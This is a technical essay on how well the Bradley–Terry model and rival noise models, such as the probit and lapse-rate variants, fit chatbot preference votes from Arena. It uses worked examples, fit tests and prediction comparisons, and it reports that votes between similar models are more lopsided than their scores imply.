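# How well Bradley–Terry and rival noise models fit human and AI preference votes

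## What the Bradley–Terry model assumes about a vote

The Bradley–Terry model uses the results of paired comparisons to give each item a single score. It assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Ernst Zermelo developed the model for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Researchers have since applied it to college sports, animal behavior, wine tasting and much else (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

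The Bradley–Terry model has two main uses in AI. Public leaderboards use it to rank chatbots from people's votes between pairs of answers. Developers use it to train reward models, which score an answer given its prompt, and then use those scores to train a chatbot.

People disagree, skim and misjudge, so the better answer sometimes loses a vote. Any method that recovers scores from votes has to assume something about how often that happens, and this assumption is called its noise model. Bradley–Terry is the usual choice. If voters do not behave as it assumes, the gaps between scores will be wrong, and their order may be too.

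### The votes

The best-known collection of chatbot votes comes from Arena, a website that began in April 2023 as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed language models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and only votes cast before the names appear count toward the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. By 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

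Outside researchers use the parts of this data that the site has released. *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, offered 33,000 conversations with votes. A log of 1,799,991 battles followed in August 2024. Each record in the log leaves out the text of the prompt and answers but gives their lengths, the two models' names, the vote, the time, the language of the prompt, the number of turns, some tags for the kind of prompt, and a scrambled identifier that LMSYS derived from the voter's network address.

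In July 2025, LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 full conversations, each with its vote, a session number and the vote's place within that session, but did not include voter identities. Researchers can therefore read what each voter saw, which the 2024 log doesn't show, but they can't identify returning voters or follow them for months, as they can in that log.

LMArena's open-source ranking code can fit a basic leaderboard from just three fields: the first model, the second model and the winner.

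Reward-model data looks similar at first, since each record holds a prompt, two answers, and a mark for the one the annotator preferred. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site's founding paper, compares the site's votes with two such collections. Anthropic's HH dataset had 338,704 conversations from 143 people in one language, and OpenAssistant had 66,497 from 13,500 people in 35 languages. Chatbot Arena then had 243,329 from about 90,000 people.

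The larger difference is that the competitors on Arena are models, while in reward-model data they are individual answers. Two models can meet hundreds of times on Arena, so anyone can count how often one beats the other. Most answers in reward-model data appear in only one or a few comparisons, which is too few to measure a win rate.

### From votes to scores

Write sᵢ for the score of model i. The Bradley–Terry formula is

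P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The same rule is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

ln [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = sᵢ − sⱼ

A reward model uses the same formula but computes each score with a function r(prompt, answer), usually a neural network, instead of fitting a separate number for each competitor. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that this shared function can score answers that no annotator has compared.

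Fitting the scores works as follows. Pick some trial scores. For each vote, compute the probability that the formula gave to the result that actually occurred. Multiply these probabilities over all votes, and the product is the likelihood of the data under those scores. The fit keeps the scores that make it largest. In practice everyone works with logarithms, so the quantity to maximize is

ln L = Σ ln P(winner beats loser), summed over all votes

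The log loss is the negative of the log-likelihood divided by the number of votes, so lower is better. A vote has a loss of 0.36 if it goes to a 70% favorite and 1.20 if it goes against that favorite. Software treats the problem as a logistic regression with one column per model. Each battle is a row, with +1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all other models.

At the maximum of the likelihood, every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Given how often each pair met, the fit therefore depends only on each model's win total. Hamilton and colleagues trace this property to work by Bühlmann and Huber in 1963. Suppose A beat B once, B beat C once and C beat A once. Reversing all three results would leave every model with the same number of wins, so the scores would not change. The scores therefore don't show circular preferences, and finding them requires looking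 at the results for each pair.

Leaderboards report scores in Elo points, the unit used in chess. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) converts a score in base-10 log-odds to Elo points by multiplying it by 400 and adding 1,000. A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and one unit of natural log-odds is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead should win 76%. The top two models on Arena's November 2026 list stood at 1,527 and 1,520, so the leader should win 51% of the battles between them. Even the model in 15th place, at 1,493, should win 45% of its battles against the leader.

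Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the differences between models' scores, so adding 50 points to every score changes no prediction. Someone therefore has to choose the overall level, and LMArena did so by fixing the score of an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114.

The Elo method from chess, which gave the points their name, is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. After every game, it raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, by more when the result was a surprise. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that each update is a small step towards higher likelihood, and that for win-or-lose results the match is exact only with the logistic curve. Arena first used Elo updating, then switched to fitting all the votes at once. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and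 Elo Models*, explain that the batch fit has an advantage because it settles on the true scores "when such a θ∗ exists", where θ∗ stands for those scores, whereas the running Elo score never does.

The classic arguments for the Bradley–Terry formula give reasons to find it natural, but they are not evidence that people comparing chatbots follow it. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each item's appeal varies from one comparison to the next and that the item with more appeal at that moment wins. If the variation is normally distributed, this gives the probit model, Bradley–Terry's oldest rival. If it follows the Gumbel distribution, which is also bell-like, it gives Bradley–Terry exactly. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed the choice axiom, which holds that the relative odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. For choices between two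 options, the axiom gives the same formula.

### The product rule and its weaker cousins

The formula's most testable consequence is that, for any three models A, B and C, the odds of A beating C must equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. This follows because log-odds are score gaps, and the gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds.

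Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The odds are 70/30 = 2.33 and 60/40 = 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that A beats C are the product of these, 3.5, so A must beat C 77.8% of the time, whatever A and C are like.

To see why 3.5 makes some sense, suppose A and C never meet and are compared only through their results against B. A counts as ahead of C when A beats B and B beats C, which happens 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time. C counts as ahead when both results go the other way, which happens 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time. Ignoring the mixed cases, the ratio of 42 to 12 is again 3.5. Conversely, I. J. Good showed in 1955 that if the odds multiply in this way for every three items, then scores exist and the Bradley–Terry formula holds.

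Bradley–Terry severely restricts the win rates that pairs of models can have. With 427 models there are 90,951 pairs, each of which could in principle have any win rate, but Bradley–Terry determines all of these rates from 426 free parameters.

Weaker conditions keep part of this structure:

- The linear form keeps the scores but frees the curve. Some increasing function F exists such that P(i beats j) = F(sᵢ − sⱼ) for every pair. Bradley–Terry is the case where F is logistic, and Thurstone's model is the case where F is normal.
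- Strong stochastic transitivity drops the scores. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two win rates.
- Weak stochastic transitivity asks only that A then beat C at least half the time.

Each condition implies the next but not the one before it. The table shows this with four models. In every row, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats D 60%. Only the other three win rates change.

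| A over C | B over D | A over D | Strictest condition met | Why it fails the next stricter one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77.8% | 69.2% | 84.0% | Bradley–Terry | – |
| 80% | 70% | 90% | Linear form | The odds of A over C are 4, not 3.5 |
| 75% | 80% | 85% | Strong transitivity | No set of scores fits (see below) |
| 65% | 70% | 80% | Weak transitivity | A beats C less often than it beats B |
| 45% | 70% | 80% | None | A beats B, B beats C and C beats A |

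The second row comes from a straight line, F = 50% plus the gap, with gaps of 20, 10 and 10 percentage points between neighbors. In the third row, A beats B more often than C beats D, so under any linear form the gap from A to B is wider than the gap from C to D. Adding the gap from B to C to both shows that the gap from A to C must be wider than the gap from B to D. A should therefore beat C more often than B beats D, but A beats C 75% of the time and B beats D 80% of the time. No set of scores and increasing curve can produce the third row, even though its results look orderly at a glance.

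The last row is a cycle, which casts doubt on even the idea of a "true order" of the four models. The failures in the rows above it are milder. It matters which kind of failure the real votes show, because the remedies differ. A new curve fixes the failure in the second row but none of the others.

### What the fit estimates when the formula is false

Arena describes the order of its scores as its "best estimate of the true underlying ranking". That description depends on the noise model, because the likelihood is the probability of the votes as computed from the Bradley–Terry formula. If voters follow some other rule, the fit maximizes a number that isn't the probability of the votes, so the result isn't really a maximum-likelihood ranking.

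This can change which model ranks first. Suppose three models are compared in pairs, with 100 votes for each pair. A beats B 51 times, A beats C 60 times, and B beats C 90 times, so A has 111 wins, B has 139 and C has 50. When every pair meets equally often, Bradley–Terry scores follow the order of the win totals, so B ranks first even though A won a majority of its votes against each of the other two.

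Now suppose that each vote has the same chance of going against the true order, however far apart the two models are. Under that noise model, the most likely ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest votes. The order A, B, C contradicts 99 votes and B, A, C contradicts 101, so A ranks first. Both rankings are maximum-likelihood estimates from the same votes, but they have different winners because they are based on different noise models.

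When Chiang and colleagues set up the leaderboard, they acknowledged that the Bradley–Terry formula might be false. They define the models' scores as the values that minimize expected log loss, with every pair of models counting equally, whether or not the formula is true. They also compute standard errors with the "sandwich" estimator, which stays valid in large samples even when the formula is false. The definition is sound, but the margins of error around Arena's scores describe only how far the scores might move with a fresh batch of votes. They do not include the difference between the best Bradley–Terry fit and people's actual voting behavior.

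The equal weighting in that definition matters because the choice of pairs changes the scores themselves when the Bradley–Terry model is false, whereas it affects only their precision when the model is true. In the earlier product-rule example, if A beats C 70% of the time instead of the required 77.8%, no scores match all three win rates. With equal numbers of votes per pair, the fit predicts 67% for A over B, 57% for B over C and 73% for A over C, each about 3 points off. The fitted gap between A and C is 172 Elo points. If A and C had never met, the same voters would have produced a gap of 218.

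Arena does not show all pairs equally often, and in its early period it deliberately favored close matches, which need more votes to settle. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the regression reweights the votes so that the scores stay unbiased however often each pair is sampled. If the noise model is false, the scores are unbiased estimates of what the model would fit if every pair counted equally, which is one reasonable target among several.

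### The assumptions, one by one

The formula is short enough to hide how many separate claims it makes about a vote:

- The link curve is logistic, so every extra 100 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by the same 1.78.
- One score per model is enough, so no model has a special knack for beating one particular opponent.
- The scale is constant: a 50-point gap means the same odds between two near-identical models as between two very different ones.
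- There are no ties, and every vote names a winner.
- The order of presentation has no effect, so swapping the left and right answers would leave the odds unchanged.
- Voters and prompts are interchangeable, in that the same odds apply whoever is voting and whatever they asked.
- Votes are independent, so that once the scores are known, one vote gives no further information about the next.

Some of these assumptions fail. Two of Arena's four buttons name no winner, so analysts have to decide how to treat those votes. Moondra and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side and discard "both are bad" votes. Independence is also doubtful. In the data LMArena described in 2025, about 30% of votes followed another vote in the same session, generally from the same person on the same topic. The site passes the earlier winning answer to both new models as context, so one vote affects the next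 comparison.

Arena also no longer fits the Bradley–Terry formula alone. It has added terms for the style of an answer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that it added two more terms in May 2026, after it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. One accounts for an advantage to the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies in the chat. Each term relaxes only one of the model's assumptions.

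In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) found significant departures from Bradley–Terry in most of the competitive datasets they examined, but a noise model can fail on any item in the list and still rank the models correctly. For instance, an advantage for the left-hand answer narrows the gaps between models but keeps their order if every pair appears equally often in both left-right orders. Correlated votes can make the margins of error too small without favoring any model.

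With enough votes, Bradley–Terry scores put the models in the right order even if the link curve is wrong, provided that strong stochastic transitivity holds and every pair carries equal weight. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if A beats B at least half the time, A also does at least as well as B against every third model. With equal weights, A's win total is therefore at least as high as B's, and the Bradley–Terry scores follow the order of the win totals.

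This guarantee doesn't cover the 300 votes above. A narrowly beats B, and B beats C by a wide margin, but A beats C only 60% of the time, while strong transitivity requires at least 90%. B's wide margin over C leads Bradley–Terry to rank B above A, even though A beats B head to head.

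## Tests of the logistic and probit models on Arena votes

The first assumption on that list is the logistic link curve. Thurstone's probit model uses the normal curve instead, which is so similar that distinguishing the two takes very lopsided pairs or a great many votes. Researchers have tried both on Arena votes, and both fail once the data are large enough. Most of the misfit therefore probably comes from something other than the choice between these two curves.

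### How far apart the curves are

Both curves give 50% at a gap of zero and flatten out towards 0% and 100%. They use different units, so a fair comparison requires stretching the normal curve by a factor of about 1.7, which brings it as close to the logistic as possible. The two win rates then never differ by more than one percentage point.

| Score gap (Elo points) | Win rate, logistic | Win rate, probit | Upsets, logistic | Upsets, probit |
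|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 63.2% | 1 in 2.8 | 1 in 2.7 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 75.1% | 1 in 4.2 | 1 in 4.0 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 91.2% | 1 in 11 | 1 in 11 |
| 600 | 96.9% | 97.9% | 1 in 33 | 1 in 47 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 99.7% | 1 in 101 | 1 in 293 |

The logistic and probit curves differ noticeably only in the tails, where the probit predicts far fewer upsets. The ratings of Arena's leading models are too close together to fall in the tails. In November 2026, 34 points separated first place from fifteenth. With that gap, the lower model would get 45.1% of the votes under the logistic and 45.4% under the probit.

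The same pattern appears when win rates are chained. In the earlier product-rule example, A beat B 70% of the time and B beat C 60% of the time, which gave A a 77.8% win rate against C. The probit adds gaps on the normal scale (0.524 + 0.253 = 0.778), which gives 78.2%. Even if the first two rates were known exactly, it would take about 47,000 battles between A and C for that difference to reach two standard errors. If both rates are 95%, the logistic odds are 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, so C beats A about once in 360 battles, while under the probit C wins about once in 2,000.

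*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) gives the usual case for the logistic model over the probit, that its heavier tails fit real data better and that it is easier to compute with. For the claim about fit, it cites a general work on paired comparisons from 2001, which predates chatbot votes.

### What each fit takes from the votes

The formula shows why a Bradley–Terry fit needs only the win totals. The log of the chance that i beats j is sᵢ − ln(exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)). Summed over all votes, the first term gives each model's score times its number of wins. The second term is the same whichever model wins, so the fit does not depend on which opponents a model beat.

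No other curve has this property, and Hamilton and colleagues give the proof. If the likelihood depends only on the totals, reversing a circle of three results cannot change it. The odds around the circle must therefore multiply to 1, which is the product rule. Fang and colleagues note that, of all win-rate tables that give each item the same average result, the Bradley–Terry table has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds the least further structure.

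Under the probit, it matters who beat whom, not just how many battles each model won. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Under the logistic, C then beats A once in 17 battles. The results "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" have a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/17, or 3.8%, and the three opposite results have a chance of 0.2 × 0.2 × 16/17, which is also 3.8%. Under the probit, C beats A only 4.6% of the time, so the first set of results has a 3.0% chance and the second 3.8%. A, B and C each win once in both sets, but the first set contains one large upset and the second contains two smaller ones, and the probit gives the large upset a lower probability than the logistic does.

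The probit fit therefore gives upsets more weight. In a logistic fit, each vote's influence on the scores is proportional to the result minus the predicted chance. The probit multiplies this influence by a factor that grows with the gap between the scores. The factor is 36% larger for a 95% favorite than for an even pair, and 69% larger for a 99% favorite. Even with this extra weight, the probit also ranks model B first, ahead of A, in the earlier example with 300 votes.

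Heavy weight on upsets is a handicap if some votes are careless. Suppose a share ε of voters click at random. Psychologists call this share the lapse rate, and it changes the win rate to

P(i beats j) = (1 − ε) F(sᵢ − sⱼ) + ε/2

With a 5% lapse rate, no model can win more than 97.5% of its battles. If the two 95% win rates in the earlier chain are the rates among attentive voters, then with 5% lapses C beats A once in 36 battles under the logistic and once in 39 under the probit. Random clicks at this rate hide nearly all of the difference between the curves in the one region where it was large.

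Lapses also shrink the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores, especially the wide ones. At a 5% lapse rate, Bradley–Terry would infer a gap of 67 Elo points from the win rate for a true gap of 70, and a gap of 443 from the win rate for a true gap of 512. The models stay in the same order because the win rate in the formula above still rises with the gap.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) fitted a lapse rate of this kind to four AI judges and got values between 0% and 7%. People voting on a free website may well lapse more often.

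### Measuring the distance from the model

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, built a test of whether any set of scores, passed through a chosen curve F, could have produced the votes. The test works for either the logistic or the probit curve.

1. Split the votes for each pair at random into two halves.
2. Fit the scores to the first half by maximum likelihood.
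3. Use the second half to estimate, for each pair, the squared difference between the true win rate p and the predicted rate F. Add these up over all pairs.
4. Simulate 400 sets of votes that do obey the model, compute the same total for each, and take the 95th percentile as the threshold. A real total above the threshold counts against the model.

The third step needs some care. The obvious estimate squares the difference between the observed win rate and F, but the observed rate is itself noisy. For an even pair with 100 votes, chance alone would make a perfect prediction look about 5 points wrong. If a model wins Z of k votes, Makur and Singh use

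Z(Z − 1) / (k(k − 1)) − 2F · Z/k + F²

The first term averages exactly p², so the whole expression averages (p − F)², with no contribution from noise. The expression can be negative for a single pair.

To simulate the votes in the fourth step, Makur and Singh drew random scores from a range in which a model at the top would beat one at the bottom 98% of the time. Clustered scores gave nearly the same threshold.

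Makur and Singh applied the test to Arena votes, starting with the 5 models that had the most battles and working up to the top 21. They used at most 200 votes per pair and dropped pairs with fewer than 30. Because the result depends on how the votes are split, they repeated the split many times. About 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold for small groups of models, compared with about 60% for all 21. The logistic and probit models gave similar results. Makur and Singh conclude that a single scale suits groups of about nine models.

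That conclusion depends on the test being equally sensitive at every group size, but it is more sensitive in larger groups. For groups in which every pair has k votes, they found a threshold of about 0.75n/k, where n is the number of models. The total covers n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the threshold corresponds to a typical error per pair of √(0.75 / (k(n − 1))). With 200 votes for every ordered pair, this is 3.1 percentage points for 5 models, 2.2 points for 9 and 1.4 points for 21. With fewer votes it is larger. If Bradley–Terry were off by 2 points everywhere, the test would usually accept it in a small group and reject it in a large one. The rise from 10% to 60% may therefore show only that the test becomes more sensitive as groups grow.

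Makur and Singh treat the 60% figure as an estimate of the test's power, its chance of detecting the misfit. All the splits reuse the same votes, so their rejections aren't independent.

The test counts "A shown first, B second" and "B shown first, A second" as separate pairs with separate win rates. The formula has no term for order, so a position effect would register as misfit. If being shown first raised every answer's chance of winning by just 1.4 points, that alone would bring the total for 21 models up to the threshold. Some of the rejection could therefore come from a position effect rather than from the shape of either curve.

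### Adding information that should not help

Tang and colleagues studied 1,493,621 Arena battles among 129 models. Before running any tests, they swapped the two sides of each battle with probability one half to remove the order of presentation.

If Bradley–Terry is true, two models' scores contain everything that helps to predict a battle between them, so extra features learned from other battles should be useless. The test splits the battles in half at random and uses one half to construct two features for each pair of models. It then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the other half twice, with and without the features. The test statistic is twice the improvement in log-likelihood. If the features are useless, it follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom and averages about 2.

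They first tried the two models' own scores from the training half as features, and on Arena the test did not reject Bradley–Terry. This result was almost guaranteed, so it is not evidence for Bradley–Terry. Any weighted sum of two scores is a multiple of their difference plus a multiple of their total. The refitted scores can absorb the difference. The total stays the same when the answers swap sides, so it can't help predict which side will win when sides are assigned at random.

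For Arena and a few other datasets with many battles per item, Tang and colleagues then designed different features. They gave each model two numbers, u and v, fitted the log-odds on the training half as uᵢvⱼ − uⱼvᵢ, and used the two products as the new features. With these features, the statistic was 73.1, and Bradley–Terry failed the test.

The paper reports a p-value (the chance of a statistic at least this large if Bradley–Terry were true) of 0.001, which doesn't match the test. Even with the conservative correction that Tang and colleagues apply, a statistic of 73.1 on two degrees of freedom has a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Bradley–Terry is rejected at either value, and a second attempt at choosing features does little to weaken that result.

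It is less clear what the features picked up. When the v's are positive, the expression can be rewritten:

uᵢvⱼ − uⱼvᵢ = vᵢvⱼ (uᵢ/vᵢ − uⱼ/vⱼ)

This is an ordinary score gap, with u/v as the score, multiplied by a factor that depends on the pair. It can describe votes that are more decisive for some models than for others, without any cycles. If the v's have mixed signs, it can also describe cycles. The statistic does not distinguish between these two cases.

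Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, also finds that a single score per model does not fit Arena votes. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds around any closed loop of models (A against B, B against C, C against A) must add up to zero. Xing finds totals that differ from zero by more than sampling noise would explain. Such totals can occur even when A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so they do not imply that the models beat each other in a cycle.

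### Predicting the next vote

A model can fail a significance test and still predict well. Tang and colleagues compared five rating methods by predicting each result in a dataset from the earlier ones and averaging the log loss. Predicting a 50% chance every time would score 0.6931. The table gives each method's average loss for Arena, the card game Hearthstone (where the competitors are types of deck) and the video game StarCraft.

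| Method | What it fits | Arena | Hearthstone | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | One score, logistic curve | 0.6607 | 0.6898 | 0.5713 |
| Glicko | One score and its uncertainty, logistic curve | 0.6602 | 0.6893 | 0.5689 |
| TrueSkill | One score and its uncertainty, normal curve | 0.6611 | 0.6894 | 0.5828 |
| Elo2k | A vector rating, eight numbers per item | 0.6611 | 0.6847 | 0.5832 |
| Pairwise | A free win rate for every pair | 0.6619 | 0.6853 | 0.6753 |
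| *Games per item* | | *23,157* | *4,626* | *39* |

The five methods perform almost equally well on Arena votes. The best and worst differ by 0.0017, about a twentieth of the best method's improvement over a coin toss.

Tang and colleagues explain results like these by splitting the total loss into misfit, which remains even with the best fixed settings chosen in hindsight, and regret, the extra loss from having to learn those settings along the way. A flexible method has less misfit but more to learn. Elo's average regret is at most a constant times √(N/T), for N items and T games, even when the Bradley–Terry formula is false. A method that fits a separate win rate for every pair has N(N − 1)/2 numbers to learn instead of N. StarCraft, with 22,000 players and 39 games for each, has too few games to learn that many, and the pairwise method does barely better than a coin toss there.

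The explanation was tested on runs of 100,000 artificial games in which the players had a true order but their win rates did not follow Bradley–Terry. With 1,000 players, Elo outperformed the flexible methods because its regret was low. With 100 players, the flexible methods could outperform Elo when their misfit was lower. In the real datasets, high regret typically held the flexible methods back until there were about 1,000 times as many games as players.

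Arena is far past that point, with 11,600 times as many battles as models, so sparse data can't be the reason that Elo keeps up. In an appendix, Tang and colleagues single out Arena because, even in hindsight, the best vector rating fits hardly better than the best single scores. Hearthstone has fewer games per item than Arena, yet the vector rating beats Elo there by 0.0051, so the method can find structure in matchups when there is enough of it.

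Bakshi and colleagues got a similar result when they fit models in batch to 1.8 million Arena votes and tested them on held-out votes. Plain Bradley–Terry, extended to predict ties, had a log loss of about 1,050 millinats (thousandths of a nat) per vote. Flexible models with hundreds of extra parameters reduced this by at most 0.2 millinats, and they did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs of AI models that were missing from the training data.

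### Which curve the votes favor

The difference between Elo's loss on Arena (0.6607) and TrueSkill's (0.6611) is too small to show that the logistic curve fits better. Elo and Glicko both use that curve and differ by more than 0.0004, and TrueSkill's own update rule and settings could easily account for a difference of that size. Glicko is a closer match to TrueSkill than Elo is, since both track uncertainty. Glicko's loss is 0.0009 lower than TrueSkill's on Arena, but TrueSkill beats Glicko on five of the eight datasets.

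Bakshi and colleagues found a better clue incidentally. For each pair of models, they compared the log-odds in direct battles with the log-odds implied by results against shared opponents. If Bradley–Terry holds, the slope of one on the other is 1. The slope was 0.99 for pairs of models from different labs, and 1.08 for the 20% of those pairs with the closest scores.

The two curves make different predictions for such close pairs. Suppose two nearly equal models both beat a shared opponent about 80% of the time. Under the probit, log-odds rise faster at wide gaps than at narrow ones, so results against that opponent would exaggerate the small difference between the two models, giving a slope of about 0.91. A logistic curve with a 5% lapse rate gives about 1.05. The measured slope of 1.08 suggests that the tails are even heavier than the logistic's, which would count against the probit. The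 evidence is weak because Bakshi and colleagues give no margin of error, and models with close scores may resemble each other in ways that affect the votes.

*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) fits a logistic model to simulated results with normal noise and finds that one score is off by more than 0.16, while a method that does not assume a particular curve gets it almost exactly right. The logistic fit is also off when the noise is logistic with a different spread, even though the curve is then correct and only the units are wrong. Much of the reported bias may therefore be a change of units, which would not alter any predicted win rate.

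Another approach is to estimate the shape of the curve from the votes. In 1990, Hal Stern proposed a family of models in which each side scores points at random at its own rate, and the first to reach a target number wins. A target of one point gives Bradley–Terry exactly, and a large target approaches the probit. Fitting the target to the votes would directly test Bradley–Terry against the probit.

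Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, goes further and assumes only that the curve never falls. The method alternates between fitting scores with the current curve and redrawing the curve through the observed win rates, pooling neighboring score gaps wherever the rates are out of order. This improved predictions and rankings for football, baseball and tennis, but Yamasaki did not try it on chatbot votes. The fitted curve can predict a 0% chance of winning, which makes the log loss infinite if that side then wins.

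### When models or voters change

All of these tests assume that a model's score stays constant. If it changes, votes that follow Bradley–Terry at every moment can still break the product rule when pooled. Suppose models A, B and C start equal, and only A improves, until it beats either of the others 70% of the time. If A meets B only before the improvement and C only after it, the pooled votes will have A level with B, B level with C, and A beating C 70% of the time, which no set of fixed scores can produce.

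Drift can occur even when the model doesn't change. Chen and colleagues studied models whose versions stayed the same, and attribute part of the rise in "both are bad" votes to voters becoming harder to please. A change in voters' standards can also change which model wins a battle, if voters start to reward different qualities.

Arena's uneven matchmaking makes this worse. Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the scores of the two models in a battle, so strong models tend to meet other strong models. They also worried that adaptive pairing could leak information between the two halves of their data, so they ran a second test using the two models' running Elo scores just before each battle, which depend only on past battles. The test statistic was 872 with a small Elo step size and 819 with a larger one.

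Those numbers are much larger than the 73.1 from the first test, but they come from a broader test. A running score differs from a fixed score mainly in following changes over time, so drift alone could produce a large statistic even if the logistic curve were perfect. Makur and Singh saw something similar in basketball. Their test accepted both curves for NBA results from a few recent seasons but increasingly rejected them as they pooled more years, over which teams change.

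But drift explains little of the largest departure from Bradley–Terry that Bakshi and colleagues found, which is in votes between versions of the same model. The departure barely changed when they gave every model a separate score for each week, so that the fit compared only votes from the same week.

### From significance to size

With 1.5 million votes, almost any departure from a formula is statistically significant. The statistic of 73.1 came from about 747,000 battles, so the improvement was 0.05 millinats per battle. In the 33,000 conversations that LMSYS released in 2023, the same misfit would have been too small to notice, because it would have added only about 1.6 to a statistic that averages 2 by chance.

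Near even odds, an error of e in the predicted win rate adds about 2e² to the log loss, so the 0.05 millinats correspond to a typical error of half a percentage point. The total misfit is at least this large, because this figure covers only what two added features could capture.

Using a broader measure, Bakshi and colleagues found that results for pairs of models scattered 1.71 times as much as chance alone would produce in the log that ends in August 2024, and 1.13 times as much in the 2025 release. The fit may look much better in the 2025 release because it has fewer decisive votes per pair, roughly 90 compared with 430. Chance scatter is larger with fewer votes and hides more of the misfit. If every pair had the average number of votes, the excess scatter would be about 2 percentage points in both releases.

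Votes cast by the same person in the same session are not independent, which alone adds scatter, so some of those 2 points may not reflect misfit in the win rates. This would also help explain why flexible models, which can fit odd pairings, gain so little on new votes.

Small differences in log loss can hide errors that matter to some people. Predicting 55% when the true rate is 57% adds only 0.8 millinats to the log loss, less than a thousandth of the total that Bakshi and colleagues report. Yet for two evenly matched models, 2 percentage points correspond to about 14 Elo points, twice the gap between first and second place on Arena's November 2026 list. Such an error in one pairing changes a model's overall score by much less, because the score averages over many opponents.

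## Votes between similar models

Arena votes systematically violate the assumption that a given score gap means the same odds for every pair of models. Votes between related models are more lopsided than the models' scores imply, most of all between versions of the same model. Psychologists and economists found similar patterns in other kinds of choices long before chatbots existed.

### Why near-copies should produce lopsided votes

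*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a 1969 experiment in which prison inmates picked the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and inmates comparing those two picked each half the time. A third, slightly larger rectangle won 85% of its comparisons with the one of similar shape, but only 67% with the other. Bradley–Terry gives the two equal rectangles the same score, so it predicts that the larger one wins equally often against both. The difference in area was the same in both comparisons, but people saw it more easily when the shapes were similar.

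The statistician L. J. Savage gave a similar example. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, the same except for a few small improvements such as a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle, but still can't decide between it and the pony.

Two versions of a chatbot, like the two bicycles, share most of their strengths and weaknesses. What a voter likes or dislikes in both answers cancels out, so the vote depends on the few things that differ. Answers from unrelated models differ in many ways, and a voter's taste can easily outweigh a small difference in quality.

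The economist Gérard Debreu applied the same idea to larger menus in 1960. His options were a Debussy quartet and two recordings of one Beethoven symphony under different conductors. Later writers replaced the music with a car, a red bus and a blue bus. Suppose half of travelers take the car and half take the red bus, and then a blue bus is added that differs only in color. Bierlaire shows in *Nested logit models* that the logit model, which extends Bradley–Terry to menus of any size, gives each option a third. It would be more sensible for the car to keep its half and the buses to split the rest. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) credit Debreu with anticipating the best-known violation of Luce's choice axiom.

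Correlated noise can explain both the rectangles and the buses. Suppose that in a given vote the answer from model i has appeal sᵢ + εᵢ, where the noise εᵢ is normal with variance σ². Let ρᵢⱼ be the correlation between the noise of i and the noise of j. Model i wins if its appeal is greater, so what matters is the noise in the difference:

Var(εᵢ − εⱼ) = σ² + σ² − 2ρᵢⱼσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρᵢⱼ)

With Φ for the normal curve, the win rate is

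P(i beats j) = Φ( (sᵢ − sⱼ) / (σ√(2(1 − ρᵢⱼ))) )

A higher correlation leaves the score gap as it is and shrinks the noise around it. Compared with an ordinary pair whose noise has correlation ρ₀, the gap therefore counts k times as much, where

k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρᵢⱼ))

If ordinary pairs have uncorrelated noise and two versions of a model have a correlation of 0.5, then k is 1.41. Bakshi and colleagues put this multiplier, which they call decisiveness, into the Bradley–Terry formula:

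ln [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = kᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)

A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. The derivation uses the normal curve but the formula uses the logistic, so correlations calculated from k are approximate.

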